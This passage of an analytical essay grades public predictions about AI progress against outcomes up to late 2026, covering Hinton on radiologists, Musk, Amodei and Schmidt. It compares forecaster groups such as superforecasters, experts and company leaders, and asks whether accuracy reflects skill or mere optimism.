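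A follow-up, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014), studied five cases in detail and concluded that experts were generally overconfident and that models did better than expert judgment. Five famous cases are weak evidence for these conclusions, since a prediction may become famous because it failed.

### Recent predictions

| Who and when | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 |
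|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists", though "It might be 10 years" | 2021, or 2026 | Not by 2021, close by 2026 |
| Elon Musk, April 2024 | AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" | End of 2025 | No |
| Yann LeCun, October 2024 | Human-level AI "will take several years if not a decade" | About 2034 | Open |
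| Sam Altman, January 2025 | The first AI agents may "join the workforce" | End of 2025 | Depends on the reading |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months | September 2025 | No, but reached at Anthropic within 18 months |
| Eric Schmidt, July 2025 | Rapid progress by AI in mathematics | Unclear | Yes |
| Gary Marcus, on Schmidt's forecast | "pure fantasy" | None | Wrong |

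Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, also said at a 2016 conference that people should stop training radiologists. The remark spread widely, and The New Republic published a young radiologist's account of a wave of articles announcing the end of the profession. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, recalls that nobody on stage objected. Gans distinguishes the prediction that AI would read scans from the advice to stop training radiologists, which depended on matters outside Hinton's field.

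The advice was bad. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active radiologists in the US has grown by about 10% in ten years and that they earned an average of $571,000 in 2025. Case loads rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025. The US government's health programs pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading.

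Gans cites an estimate that diagnosis takes up about a third of a radiologist's time. If AI doubled the speed of diagnosis, it would save roughly a sixth of the work on each case. If the number of cases also rose by 25%, the total work would be 1.25 × 5/6, or about 1.04 times what it was before, so hospitals would need slightly more radiologists even though AI had halved the diagnosis time per case.

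Hinton's prediction has held up better than his advice. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a test that scored 16 AI models on 200 cases and deducted points for confident mistakes. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000, and the best model scored 758. On accuracy alone, the best models nearly matched the radiologists. In the first version of the test, in September 2025, radiologists got 83% right and the best model about 30%. Hinton's five-year estimate was much too short, but his ten-year estimate was nearly right, at least on this test.

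In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. In June 2026, in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, he explained that cheaper readings had led doctors to order more scans. He also said he had known little about the job, because his idea of a radiologist came from a former student who interpreted scans all day and never talked to people.

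### Dates that slip

Musk's forecast came in an interview with the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, reported by Fortune (2024). In the same interview he said that AI smarter than the smartest human was "probably next year, within two years", according to the Otago Daily Times' *Musk predicts AI smarter than the smartest human by next year*. The two-year wording moves the deadline from December 2025 to April 2026. This makes little difference to the verdict, because a leading model at the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded only about half the time on software tasks that take people around five hours, and many people finish projects that take months.

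A year before the interview, Musk had predicted "full" AGI by 2029, as The Irish Times (2024) noted. In January 2026 he told an audience at Davos that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and "no later than next year" (NDTV (2026)). His date thus went from 2029 to 2025 and then to 2026 or 2027. The last move was smaller than the time that had passed. In April 2024 the event was about 21 months away, and in January 2026 it was about 11. If a date slips by s months for every month that passes, and the event is d months away, the actual wait is

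T = d / (1 − s)

Musk's predicted date slipped 12 months in about 21.5 months, so s is about 0.56. At that rate, the wait from January 2026 is about 26 months, ending in early 2028. But two data points can't establish a rate of slippage, and his earlier forecast of 2029 doesn't fit this one at all. The formula is more useful for showing that a predicted date can get closer even as the forecaster keeps postponing it.

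Todd's correction for company leaders turns six months into six to 18, which amounts to multiplying the stated wait by one to three. Musk's 21 months would become a window from the end of 2025 to the middle of 2029, and Hinton's five years would stretch to as late as 2031. These windows are sensible for planning, but they are so wide that an event falling within one is weak support for the correction.

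Altman's prediction is harder to grade. In the blog post *Reflections*, he wrote that in 2025 "the first AI agents" "may" join the workforce and "materially change the output of companies". Coding agents changed the way many programmers worked that year, so the prediction could be called right if the emphasis is on "the first AI agents", but wrong if it requires a visible change in companies' output. Neither reading would count much against him, because he only said "may". If that means a 30% chance and the event didn't happen, the Brier score is 0.09, which is very good.

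Amodei's prediction had a clear deadline and, on the most natural reading, missed it, since AI was writing only about half of Anthropic's merged code in autumn 2025. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic stated that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September (Infobae, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September…*, 2026). September 2026 was 18 months after his remark, three times the six months he had allowed at most.

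The delay may have been shorter, because the filing doesn't show when the share first passed 90%. The head of Anthropic's coding tool had already said in January that the share was near 100%, though perhaps using a different measure.

In autumn 2025, the AI-written share of Anthropic's merged code was 20 to 30 points above the 20 to 30% that IBM's chief executive had predicted, and 40 points below Amodei's 90%. By September 2026, Amodei's figure was right for Anthropic and the other forecast was more than 60 points too low. The comparison is unfair to IBM's chief executive, who was not talking about Anthropic. Whether a wrong forecast mattered depends on what the listener was planning. An employer who trained programmers for 90% AI-written code would have been a year early, while one who planned for 25% would have been badly unprepared if their own company ended up like Anthropic.

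### Schmidt, Marcus and the sceptics

In their 2012 paper, Armstrong and Sotala distinguished "grind", progress that comes from steady work and money, from "insight", which needs a new idea that nobody can schedule. Their example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. They took its age as a hint that a solution wasn't imminent. It remained unproved until November 2026, when a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

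Todd calls Schmidt one of the few people who foresaw that AI would start to solve such problems. Todd's essay doesn't quote Schmidt's prediction or give its deadline, so readers can't check how much credit Schmidt deserves. That also depends on how many people were making predictions. If 200 prominent people each made a bold prediction with a 5% chance of coming true, about ten would be right on average. If the predictions were independent, the chance of at least one being right would be over 99.9%, so someone looking afterwards for a correct prediction would nearly always find one.

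In Schmidt's favor, Hassabis had said something similar about the Navier-Stokes problem six months earlier. Hassabis gave a date and was describing work at his own company. One possible explanation is that AI was making some mathematics depend less on insight and more on large amounts of routine work. OpenAI used some 10,000 agents on Navier-Stokes, and a person who knew how quickly companies could scale up such efforts had a basis for forecasting that most mathematicians lacked.

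Marcus's "pure fantasy" remark was wrong, but a single remark is weak evidence of how well a critic or an executive forecasts. Someone who dismissed every prediction with a bold date would have been right about Musk's in 2024 and Simon's in 1957, but wrong about Schmidt's.

Counting correct predictions overstates the skill of this kind of sceptic. Someone who announced every January from 1957 onward that human-level AI would certainly not arrive that year would have been right 69 times out of 69 by the end of 2025. If it arrived in 2027, their average Brier score would still be 1/71, or about 0.014, far better than any forecaster achieves on hard questions. But they would have given no warning in 2027, the one year when it would have been useful. A fair test of sceptics uses questions whose answers are in doubt, such as how far a benchmark score will rise in a year.

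LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, is known as a sceptic, but his forecast only partly fits that reputation. His October 2024 range of "several years" to a decade could mean anything from late 2027 to 2034, which overlaps with the dates given by people who consider themselves alarmed. He probably disagrees with them more about which methods will succeed than about when.

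### Two graded records

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects what it calls the "loudest" public predictions. As of its September 4 issue, it had settled five of 11 claims, with one hit and four misses, which were predictions by Hinton, Musk, Altman and Amodei. The State of AI Report, an annual review led by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next 12 months, and the authors grade them a year later. State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025.

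| | AI Forecast Ledger | State of AI Report |
|---|---|---|
| Whose predictions | Other people's, picked for being loud | The authors' own |
| Who grades | The Ledger, with checks by AI models | The authors |
| Settled | 5 | 69 |
| Full hits | 20% | 48% |
| 95% interval | 4% to 62% | 36% to 59% |

Even a gap this large could be due to chance, because a forecaster who is right 48% of the time would get at most one of five predictions right about 22% of the time. Under strict grading, two of the State of AI Report's ten predictions from 2025 were correct, which is also 20%. Giving half credit for five partial hits raises that year's score to 45%.

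The Ledger's result comes mostly from its selection rule. If public figures make 50 modest predictions, each with a 70% chance of coming true, and 50 striking ones, each with a 20% chance, then on average 45% of the 100 will be right. A site that follows only the striking ones will report 20% and may leave readers thinking that leaders are nearly always wrong. The Ledger's one hit, an AI gold medal at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, came from a bet between the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. A person can take a bet at ten to one on something they think has a 20% chance, so winning it doesn't show that they expected it to happen.

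Deadlines also affect the record, because a claim that something will happen "by 2029" can count as a hit early but not as a miss until 2029. AI Forecast Ledger's settled misses are mostly claims with short deadlines, and it lists three open claims as on track. If all three come true, the record will be four out of eight. The Ledger's list of claims also changes. Its August 15 issue had 12 claims, and only one of the open ones was on track. One of the 12, about agents earning revenue, was gone three weeks later.

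The wording used to grade a prediction can differ from what the person said. The Ledger grades Hinton on whether demand for radiologists fell, but it quotes him predicting that deep learning would do better than radiologists. Neither happened within his five years, though in 2026 deep learning looks close to outperforming radiologists, while a fall in demand looks far off. The Ledger's heading for LeCun, "human-level AI a decade out", gives only the later half of his range.

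The State of AI Report chooses its own questions and grades its own predictions. It says it avoids safe predictions because forecasting that nothing unusual happens "would score well and say nothing". That is a good reason, but it leaves the 48% hit rate without a baseline. The record is impressive if an informed reader would have given these events a 20% chance, but not if the reader would have said 50%. The report attached no probabilities to its predictions. If each prediction meant a 90% chance and partial hits count as misses, the Brier score is about 0.43, much worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. If each meant a 48% chance, the score is 0.25 and the predictions show no ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

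Their misses are more informative than their total. Many were early, such as a 2018 prediction that access to Asian chipmakers would become part of the US-China trade war, which did not happen within the year but had happened by 2022. Others named the right trend but the wrong company, as Hassabis did. Early predictions still count as misses, because a one-year deadline should penalize them and almost any prediction could be excused as having the right direction but the wrong date.

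With half credit for partial hits, the predictions made up to 2024 scored 75% on what the AI industry would do, 63% on research, and 38% on both geopolitics and investment. The geopolitics and investment categories contain only four predictions each.

### Commercial motive and inside access

Leaders have a reason to exaggerate and may also know things that outsiders don't. Musk's company sells a chatbot, and Fortune noted that his forecasts are often premature, especially about products he is trying to sell. But Todd found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic over the past 18 months.

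Listeners can combine the two considerations by asking how often a leader would make a claim if it were false. Suppose that a breakthrough within a year has a prior probability p, that the leader would announce it with probability a if it is really coming, and that they would announce it with probability b if it isn't. After hearing the announcement, the probability is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose a listener thinks a prediction about AI has a 20% chance of being true, and a leader would make that prediction 90% of the time if it were true. If the leader would also make it 60% of the time if it were false, hearing it should raise the listener's estimate only to 27%. If the leader would make it only 10% of the time if it were false, the estimate should rise to 69%. Access to unreleased systems widens the gap between the true and false rates, while a wish to raise money or sell a product narrows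 it.

The details of a statement give some indication of b. Hassabis named a problem, described a collaboration and gave a timeline, all of which would embarrass him if the project were making no progress. The phrase "smarter than any one human" commits the speaker to very little, because there is no agreed test for it. Anthropic's 90% figure in the filing deserves more trust than Amodei's in the interview, because a company can be sued over false statements to investors. However, Anthropic still chose what to count.

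Access seems to help leaders most in predicting what their own company's systems will do. Hassabis and Amodei were most accurate about work they could watch. Altman's prediction depended on customers changing how they work, and Hinton's advice depended on hospitals, patients and insurers. Hinton worked part-time at Google when he gave that advice, but the errors he admits to are about the job and the market, and can be explained without a commercial motive. This pattern is a guess, because the cases are few and people remember them for being striking, but it is consistent with the State of AI Report's better results on industry than on politics.

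Commercial motives can favor alarming predictions as well as cheerful ones. Amodei has warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, which may frighten the public and invite regulation but also advertises how powerful the product is. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Amodei has more recently argued that AI may transform and expand some work instead. Sceptics also have reputations and audiences to maintain. Dismissing everyone with an interest would leave few people to listen to, so it makes more sense to discount forecasts in proportion to the speaker's interest, and to give extra weight to those that would leave the speaker worse off if they failed.

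## Different forecasters on the same questions, and the features that went with accuracy

Company leaders, expert panels and scenario writers have mostly predicted different things over different periods, so nobody can rank them by hit rate alone. A fair comparison needs several kinds of forecaster to predict the same outcome. The broadest attempt is Todd's October 2026 essay, which looks back over 18 months of AI progress.

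### Todd's comparison

Todd began with his own predictions, made in his March 2025 essay and on the expert panel. He compared his panel answers with those of the panel's experts, superforecasters and members of the public, then added *AI 2027*, the AI Impacts survey and the statements of company leaders. The comparison therefore covers only what the panel and Todd's essay happened to address.

In his ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were the main group that overestimated it, and only slightly, so his rule converts their forecast of six months into a range of six to 18 months.

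The rule easily covers Hassabis's remark about the Millennium problem, since it extends his 12 to 18 months to as many as 54 and the proof took 20. Amodei's remark about code is a borderline case if "the code" means Anthropic's, and otherwise falls outside the rule. About six months after he made it, *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress* put AI's share at around 40% of all code generated and 20 to 25% of the code that went into production. On that estimate, IBM's chief executive, also a company leader, was about right for the industry when he predicted 20 to 30%. The verdict on leaders therefore depends on which ones a grader remembers.

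Tripling the wait also allows for a larger error, in years, when the wait is longer. Murphy and colleagues note that lab leaders predicted human-level or superhuman AI by 2026 to 2029. Counted from November 2025, when they wrote, Todd's rule would move the end of that window to about 2038. The panel's median expert gave AGI, if it arrives this century, a 25% chance by 2039. The definitions differ, but the rule moves the leaders' dates almost as late as the experts' early ones, so it can't show who is right about AGI.

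Todd is critical of his own record. He reports forecasting that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, and 23% on hard programming problems at the end of 2026. AI passed both 2026 figures a year early, though he says his forecasts were higher than most panelists'.

Todd's 32% forecast may have been for 2025, not 2026. The panel was asked about FrontierMath at the ends of 2025, 2027 and 2030, and the median expert said 31% for 2025 and 55% for 2027. Todd remembers his forecast as slightly bold, which fits 32% for 2025, since 32% for 2026 would have been cautious by the panel's standards. If he meant 2025, he missed by about 9 points instead of 62.

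Three of Todd's panel forecasts landed inside his ranges and two were far too low. If those were the 25th-to-75th percentile ranges that the panel collects, a well-calibrated forecaster should expect roughly this result from five questions. He may also have been too high on another question, the revenue of the leading AI companies at the end of 2026. His median was $225 billion, and OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion by July.

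### The same outcomes side by side

Several kinds of forecaster have predicted the same outcome in only a few cases. One such outcome is AI matching the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* describes a podcast in which Nate Silver predicted this would take 10 to 15 years and the economist Tyler Cowen predicted one to two. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that people who extend lines on graphs had long expected it in 2026 or 2027.

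Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters saw only a 5% chance of AI solving a Millennium problem that year. In an undated reading, Manifold's prediction market *Will an AI achieve >80% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?* stood at 45%, with 60 traders.

The table includes only forecasts recorded before the outcome. A dash marks an empty cell. A dagger marks a forecast about a different date or a differently defined outcome from the one in its row.

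| Outcome | Superforecasters | Public | AI experts | Open surveys, crowds and markets | Trends and scenarios | Leaders and commentators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025: 40.7% | About 31%, summer 2025 | 27%, summer 2025 | 31%, summer 2025 | AI Digest: 40%, around New Year 2025 | — | — |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026: 94% by September | About 55% for 2027,† summer 2025 | 38% for 2027,† summer 2025 | 55% for 2027,† summer 2025 | Manifold: 45% chance of over 80%,† undated | — | Todd: 32%, 2025 |
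| Hard programming problems, end of 2026: 33% to 53% by about the end of 2025 | Below 23%, late 2025 | Below 23%, late 2025 | 14%, late 2025 | — | — | Todd: 23%, late 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026: 3.1 hours by May | 3.5 hours, spring 2026 | 3 hours, spring 2026 | 3.4 hours, spring 2026 | — | — | Todd: 6 hours |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026: $100 billion by July | $90 billion | — | — | — | *AI 2027*: $38 billion for the top company in September,† April 2025 | Anthropic: up to $26 billion for itself,† October 2025. Todd: $225 billion† |
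| AI solves a Millennium problem: September 2026 | 5% for 2026, summer 2026 | — | Panel: 20% by 2030, summer 2025. Researchers: about 2054,† December 2024 | Metaculus: December 2035† | — | Hassabis: by mid-2026, January 2025. Todd: 7% by the end of 2027 |
| AI matches superforecasters on ForecastBench: about July 2026 | 2028, early 2026 | 2033, early 2026 | 2030, early 2026 | — | 2026–27 | Cowen: 1–2 years.† Silver: 10–15 years† |
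| Olympiad gold by the end of 2025: July 2025 | 2.3%, 2022 | — | 8.6%, 2022 | Metaculus: about 2029, July 2022 | — | — |

A third of the table's cells are empty, and few of the rest are exactly comparable, but the table still supports part of Todd's ranking. On every row where the public and the experts gave directly comparable figures, the public's forecast was lower and further from the outcome.

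His grouping of superforecasters with the public fits the 2022 tournament much better than it fits the panel. In the tournament, superforecasters were well behind the experts on the Olympiad question. On the panel's questions, they matched the experts on FrontierMath, gave slightly higher forecasts on time horizons, and were two years closer on ForecastBench. Murphy and colleagues did find that superforecasters expected slightly less progress than experts overall.

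The ranking of company leaders is even harder to check. Only two cells hold forecasts by AI companies or their heads, and the errors run in opposite directions. Hassabis was too optimistic by about two months, while Anthropic's best case for its own revenue was 60% too low by September 2026. Among commentators, one of the best forecasts of AI's forecasting skill, Cowen's, came from the same podcast as the worst, so the source alone gave no reason to prefer his.

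### Features that experiments have tested

The Forecasting Research Institute's test on the public provides good experimental evidence that rewarding accuracy improves forecasts, but only on short-range questions. Open Philanthropy analyzed a Metaculus tournament on AI progress and found that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks despite cash prizes.

Prizes presumably work by getting people to try harder, but more effort did not change the panel's forecasts much. Superforecasters spent twice as long as experts on each survey. Murphy and colleagues also report that 47% of superforecasters' written reasons were longer than 100 words, compared with 25% of experts'. The two groups still gave similar answers. Effort helps people use what they know, but it doesn't give them advance knowledge of new model releases.

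Experiments also suggest that probability training and teamwork improve accuracy, but those experiments used geopolitical questions. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' AI forecasts were still far too low after months of discussion.

In AI Impacts' experiments, changing the wording of questions moved answers by decades, but the experiments could not show which wording gives more accurate answers. Precise wording does make a forecast possible to score. *2025 in AI predictions* reports that the journalist Kevin Roose wrote in 2025 that one or more AI companies would claim to have created AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027. Anyone can check whether a company makes that claim. The same collection quotes Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of Metaculus, saying that humanity had about a year or two left to decide whether to replace itself with machines, a statement that no event could show to be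 wrong.

Carefully worded forecasts can still be ambiguous. In January 2026, Cotra gave a 20% chance that by the end of the year AI would write, from scratch, a paper that a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science could publish. By August, AI had settled more than a dozen open questions, but people told her that AI agents still couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper. In *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she calls the forecast ambiguous and says it feels beaten "in spirit".

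Using precise questions may also bias the overall record. Cotra notes that she chose her milestones partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks are disproportionately easy for AI. Benchmarks have the same problem, because organizers need questions with checkable answers, and AI developers can train most effectively on tasks that have them. A scorecard full of such questions will therefore make forecasters look more pessimistic about AI in general than they were.

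Anyone can check the effect of combining forecasts by redoing the arithmetic on the same set of answers, so the evidence is neither an experiment nor a mere association. Combining clearly helped in the 2022 tournament, but adding forecasters doesn't always help, as Wilson's results for large and small teams of bots show. Averaging also can't remove errors that forecasters share, which are most of the problem on AI questions.

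Taking the median can even discard the most accurate forecasts. On the panel, 23% of experts had a median forecast of at least 90% on FrontierMath by 2030, which is near what AI achieved in 2026. On hard programming problems, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that a quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030, while the median expert expected 33%. The institute hopes to identify who forecasts such questions accurately and see what else they believe. But to use the bolder quarter's forecasts, an organizer would have to know beforehand that they deserved more weight.

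### Features that have only gone along with accuracy

The evidence that knowing the field helps people forecast AI is correlational, because no study has randomly assigned people to learn more about AI. The best evidence comes from the 2022 tournament, where the AI experts gave the four AI outcomes, on average, about two and a half times the probability that the superforecasters did. In AI Digest's 2025 survey, Cotra came third, according to Epoch AI, although Peter Wildeford, a regular top forecaster, also did well, at 14th.

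*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* similarly concludes from Steinhardt's contests that machine learning researchers improved in the second year while superforecasters kept underestimating progress. The contests can't show that the researchers improved, because nobody recorded their opinions in the first year.

The panel provides the best evidence that field knowledge does not make a large difference. If it did, computer scientists and industry staff should forecast differently from economists and policy researchers, but Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between these groups, and few were statistically significant. The researchers in the AI Impacts survey were also the furthest off on mathematics.

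Knowing how a question will be resolved may matter more than knowing the field. Superforecasters came closer than AI experts in predicting when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. Their knowledge of how the test worked seems to have helped, judging by Good Judgment's account of their reasons.

The evidence for extrapolating the recent trend is stronger, because researchers have tested it on the same questions as human forecasters. In the 2022 tournament, it did about as well as even the median human forecast. Todd attributes some of his errors to thinking in percentage points. He now treats a benchmark jump from 2% to 4% as the same size as one from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. This rule fails at higher scores, where log-odds are a better scale.

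The panel's forecasts of time horizons show how much the choice of trend matters. The record at 80% success was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, 2026. If this horizon doubles as fast as the 50% horizons that METR usually reports, it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year with the old doubling time of seven months, matching the median expert's forecast. With a four-month doubling time, it would reach 6.4 hours, close to Todd's forecast of 6. The experts may not have reached their answers by extending the older trend.

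Extrapolating a trend on a log scale can still fail, as it did for AI companies' revenue, which grew about 4.8-fold in 2025. The superforecaster Dan Mayland extrapolated a trend of doubling each year to forecast that driverless cars will provide 2.2% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. The panel's median expert said 7.3% for 2027 and 20% for 2030. The forecasts almost agree about 2030 but differ more than threefold about 2027, so the 2027 result will show whether his trend or the experts' reasons were the better guide. Mayland told the Forecasting Research Institute that, with exponential growth, a single flat year, perhaps after an accident and a regulatory backlash, would change his forecast dramatically.

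The closest thing to an experiment on frequent updating happened by accident, when OpenAI announced o3 while AI Digest's survey was open. Later respondents came closer to the FrontierMath result. They may have differed in other ways, but most of the change surely came from the announcement. But the forecasters who gave 5% on the Millennium problems did so in the summer of 2026, after AI had started solving open problems, so they had up-to-date information and drew too little from it. Updating also can't help much when news comes out faster than surveys are run, as happened with METR's result for Mythos.

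Forecasting is generally easier at short horizons, as it was for the Metaculus crowd. In the table, though, forecasts with shorter horizons were often no more accurate, and AI Digest's respondents beat the panel on FrontierMath while forecasting further ahead. Errors did grow with the horizon when the same group forecast the same benchmark. The panel's experts were about 10 points too low for 2025, and by September 2026 the record was already 39 points above their forecast for 2027.

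### Optimism as the rival explanation

Most of these associations have a simpler explanation, which is that a period of acceleration favors optimists. Suppose a bold forecaster predicts b, a cautious one predicts c, and the result is y. The difference between their squared errors is

(b − y)² − (c − y)² = (b − c)(b + c − 2y)

The higher of two forecasts is closer to the result whenever the result is above their midpoint. For FrontierMath in 2025, AI Digest's forecast was 40% and the panel's was 31%, so the midpoint was 35.5%. The result was 40.7%, which made AI Digest's forecast closer, but this is very little evidence about the quality of anyone's reasoning.

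The ranking would have been quite different if progress had stalled. The next table shows which forecasters would have been closest if the record had stayed at an earlier level or the breakthrough had not happened.

| Question | Result if progress had stalled | Closest forecast then | Closest forecast in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 29%, the record in August 2025 | Public (27%) and experts (31%) | AI Digest respondents (40%) |
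| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.1 hours, the record in May 2026 | Public (3 hours) | Probably Todd (6 hours) |
| Millennium problem by the end of 2027 | No proof | Mayland (2%) | Hassabis (by mid-2026) |
| Olympiad gold by the end of 2025 | No gold medal | Superforecasters (2.3%) | Experts (8.6%) |

Todd's place in the second row assumes only modest further progress, since even a seven-month doubling time from May would give about 6.7 hours by the end of December. A slowdown would have favored the more cautious forecasters in every row. Todd's ranking would then have been nearly reversed, with company leaders last and the public near the top.

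The 2022 tournament shows the same thing. For its four AI outcomes, the experts' odds, p/(1 − p), were 2.7 times the superforecasters' on MATH, 3.1 times on QuALITY, 4.0 times on the Olympiad and 4.3 times on MMLU. The two groups also ranked the outcomes in nearly the same order of likelihood. The experts' forecasts therefore look roughly like the superforecasters' with the same amount of optimism added to each. Specific knowledge of the benchmarks should have made the ratios vary more, although four questions are too few to rule out that the experts used such knowledge.

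The tournament's climate experts also leaned toward expecting faster progress, and they were less accurate than the superforecasters. This suggests that experts tend to expect faster progress in their own fields, though it doesn't prove that the AI experts were lucky, because the climate experts were different people.

Some evidence goes against the rival explanation. In AI Digest's survey, respondents who expected human-level machines early made bolder forecasts, but these were no more accurate, even in a year of fast progress. The group as a whole was already close to the outcomes, so bolder forecasts could overshoot. *AI 2027* was bolder still, and by Lifland and Kokotajlo's own estimate it predicted more progress in 2025 than occurred.

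Cotra's forecasts of ten milestones for 2026 are another check, though she graded them herself with the help of two AI models. She gave five milestones an 80% chance and five a 20% chance, so if she was well calibrated, about four of the first group and one of the second should come true by the end of the year. By August 13, three of the first group had come true or probably had, including solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. In the second group, only the mathematics paper was in doubt, and AI was far from being able to plan a wedding for 100 guests. Cotra judges that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected, although people whose views she respects had told her in January that the forecasts were somewhat too bullish. Still, AI was achieving the easier tasks before the harder ones, which a uniformly optimistic forecaster would not have predicted.

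Human temperament also does not seem to fully explain low forecasts. Alexander reports that AI forecasting systems have underestimated AI progress as well. He calls the field an anomaly for forecasting techniques, though he adds that some experts deny there is a problem. The systems may have copied human forecasts, but they have no reputation to protect. A better explanation may be that people and AI systems both rely on how often things happened in the past. Murphy and colleagues found something compatible with this among the public. People who had forecast accurately in other studies did not expect systematically more or less AI progress than people who had forecast poorly.

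### What forecasters overpredicted

Few recent forecasts have been too high, but those that were are more useful than forecasts that were too low for separating skill from optimism. The AI Digest respondents' median forecast of 88% on SWE-bench Verified was too high. Epoch AI found that all the models it had tested had together solved 87% of the problems, so the median respondent was in effect expecting one model to solve every problem that any of them had solved. The respondents also overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's top problem. Those who forecast more than 5% had expected job losses and worries about AI safety to cause a jump in public concern. One Epoch AI writer compares this with economists' complaint that technologists overestimate the importance of their technology.

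These misses suggest that boldness about AI has been a poor guide to benchmarks near their ceiling and to how people and institutions react. Todd got the second right, since he agreed with most forecasters that AI would have no large effect on growth or employment by now, and he thinks it hasn't had one. Someone who was merely optimistic would have expected large effects on both. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that models get more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, and more useful at the rate people with long timelines predict. Revenue is the obvious exception, since even AI Digest's bullish respondents underestimated it.

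In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI exists, and domain experts gave 9%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. If he does, their Brier scores will be 0.98 and 0.83, and if he doesn't, they will be 0.0001 and 0.0081. Either way, the result will favor the group that leaned in the right direction, so it won't by itself show which group is more skilled. Separating skill from a general tendency to expect fast or slow progress requires the same people to answer questions whose outcomes could plausibly be fast or slow independently of each other, such as driverless rides, carbon capture, public concern and a benchmark near its ceiling.
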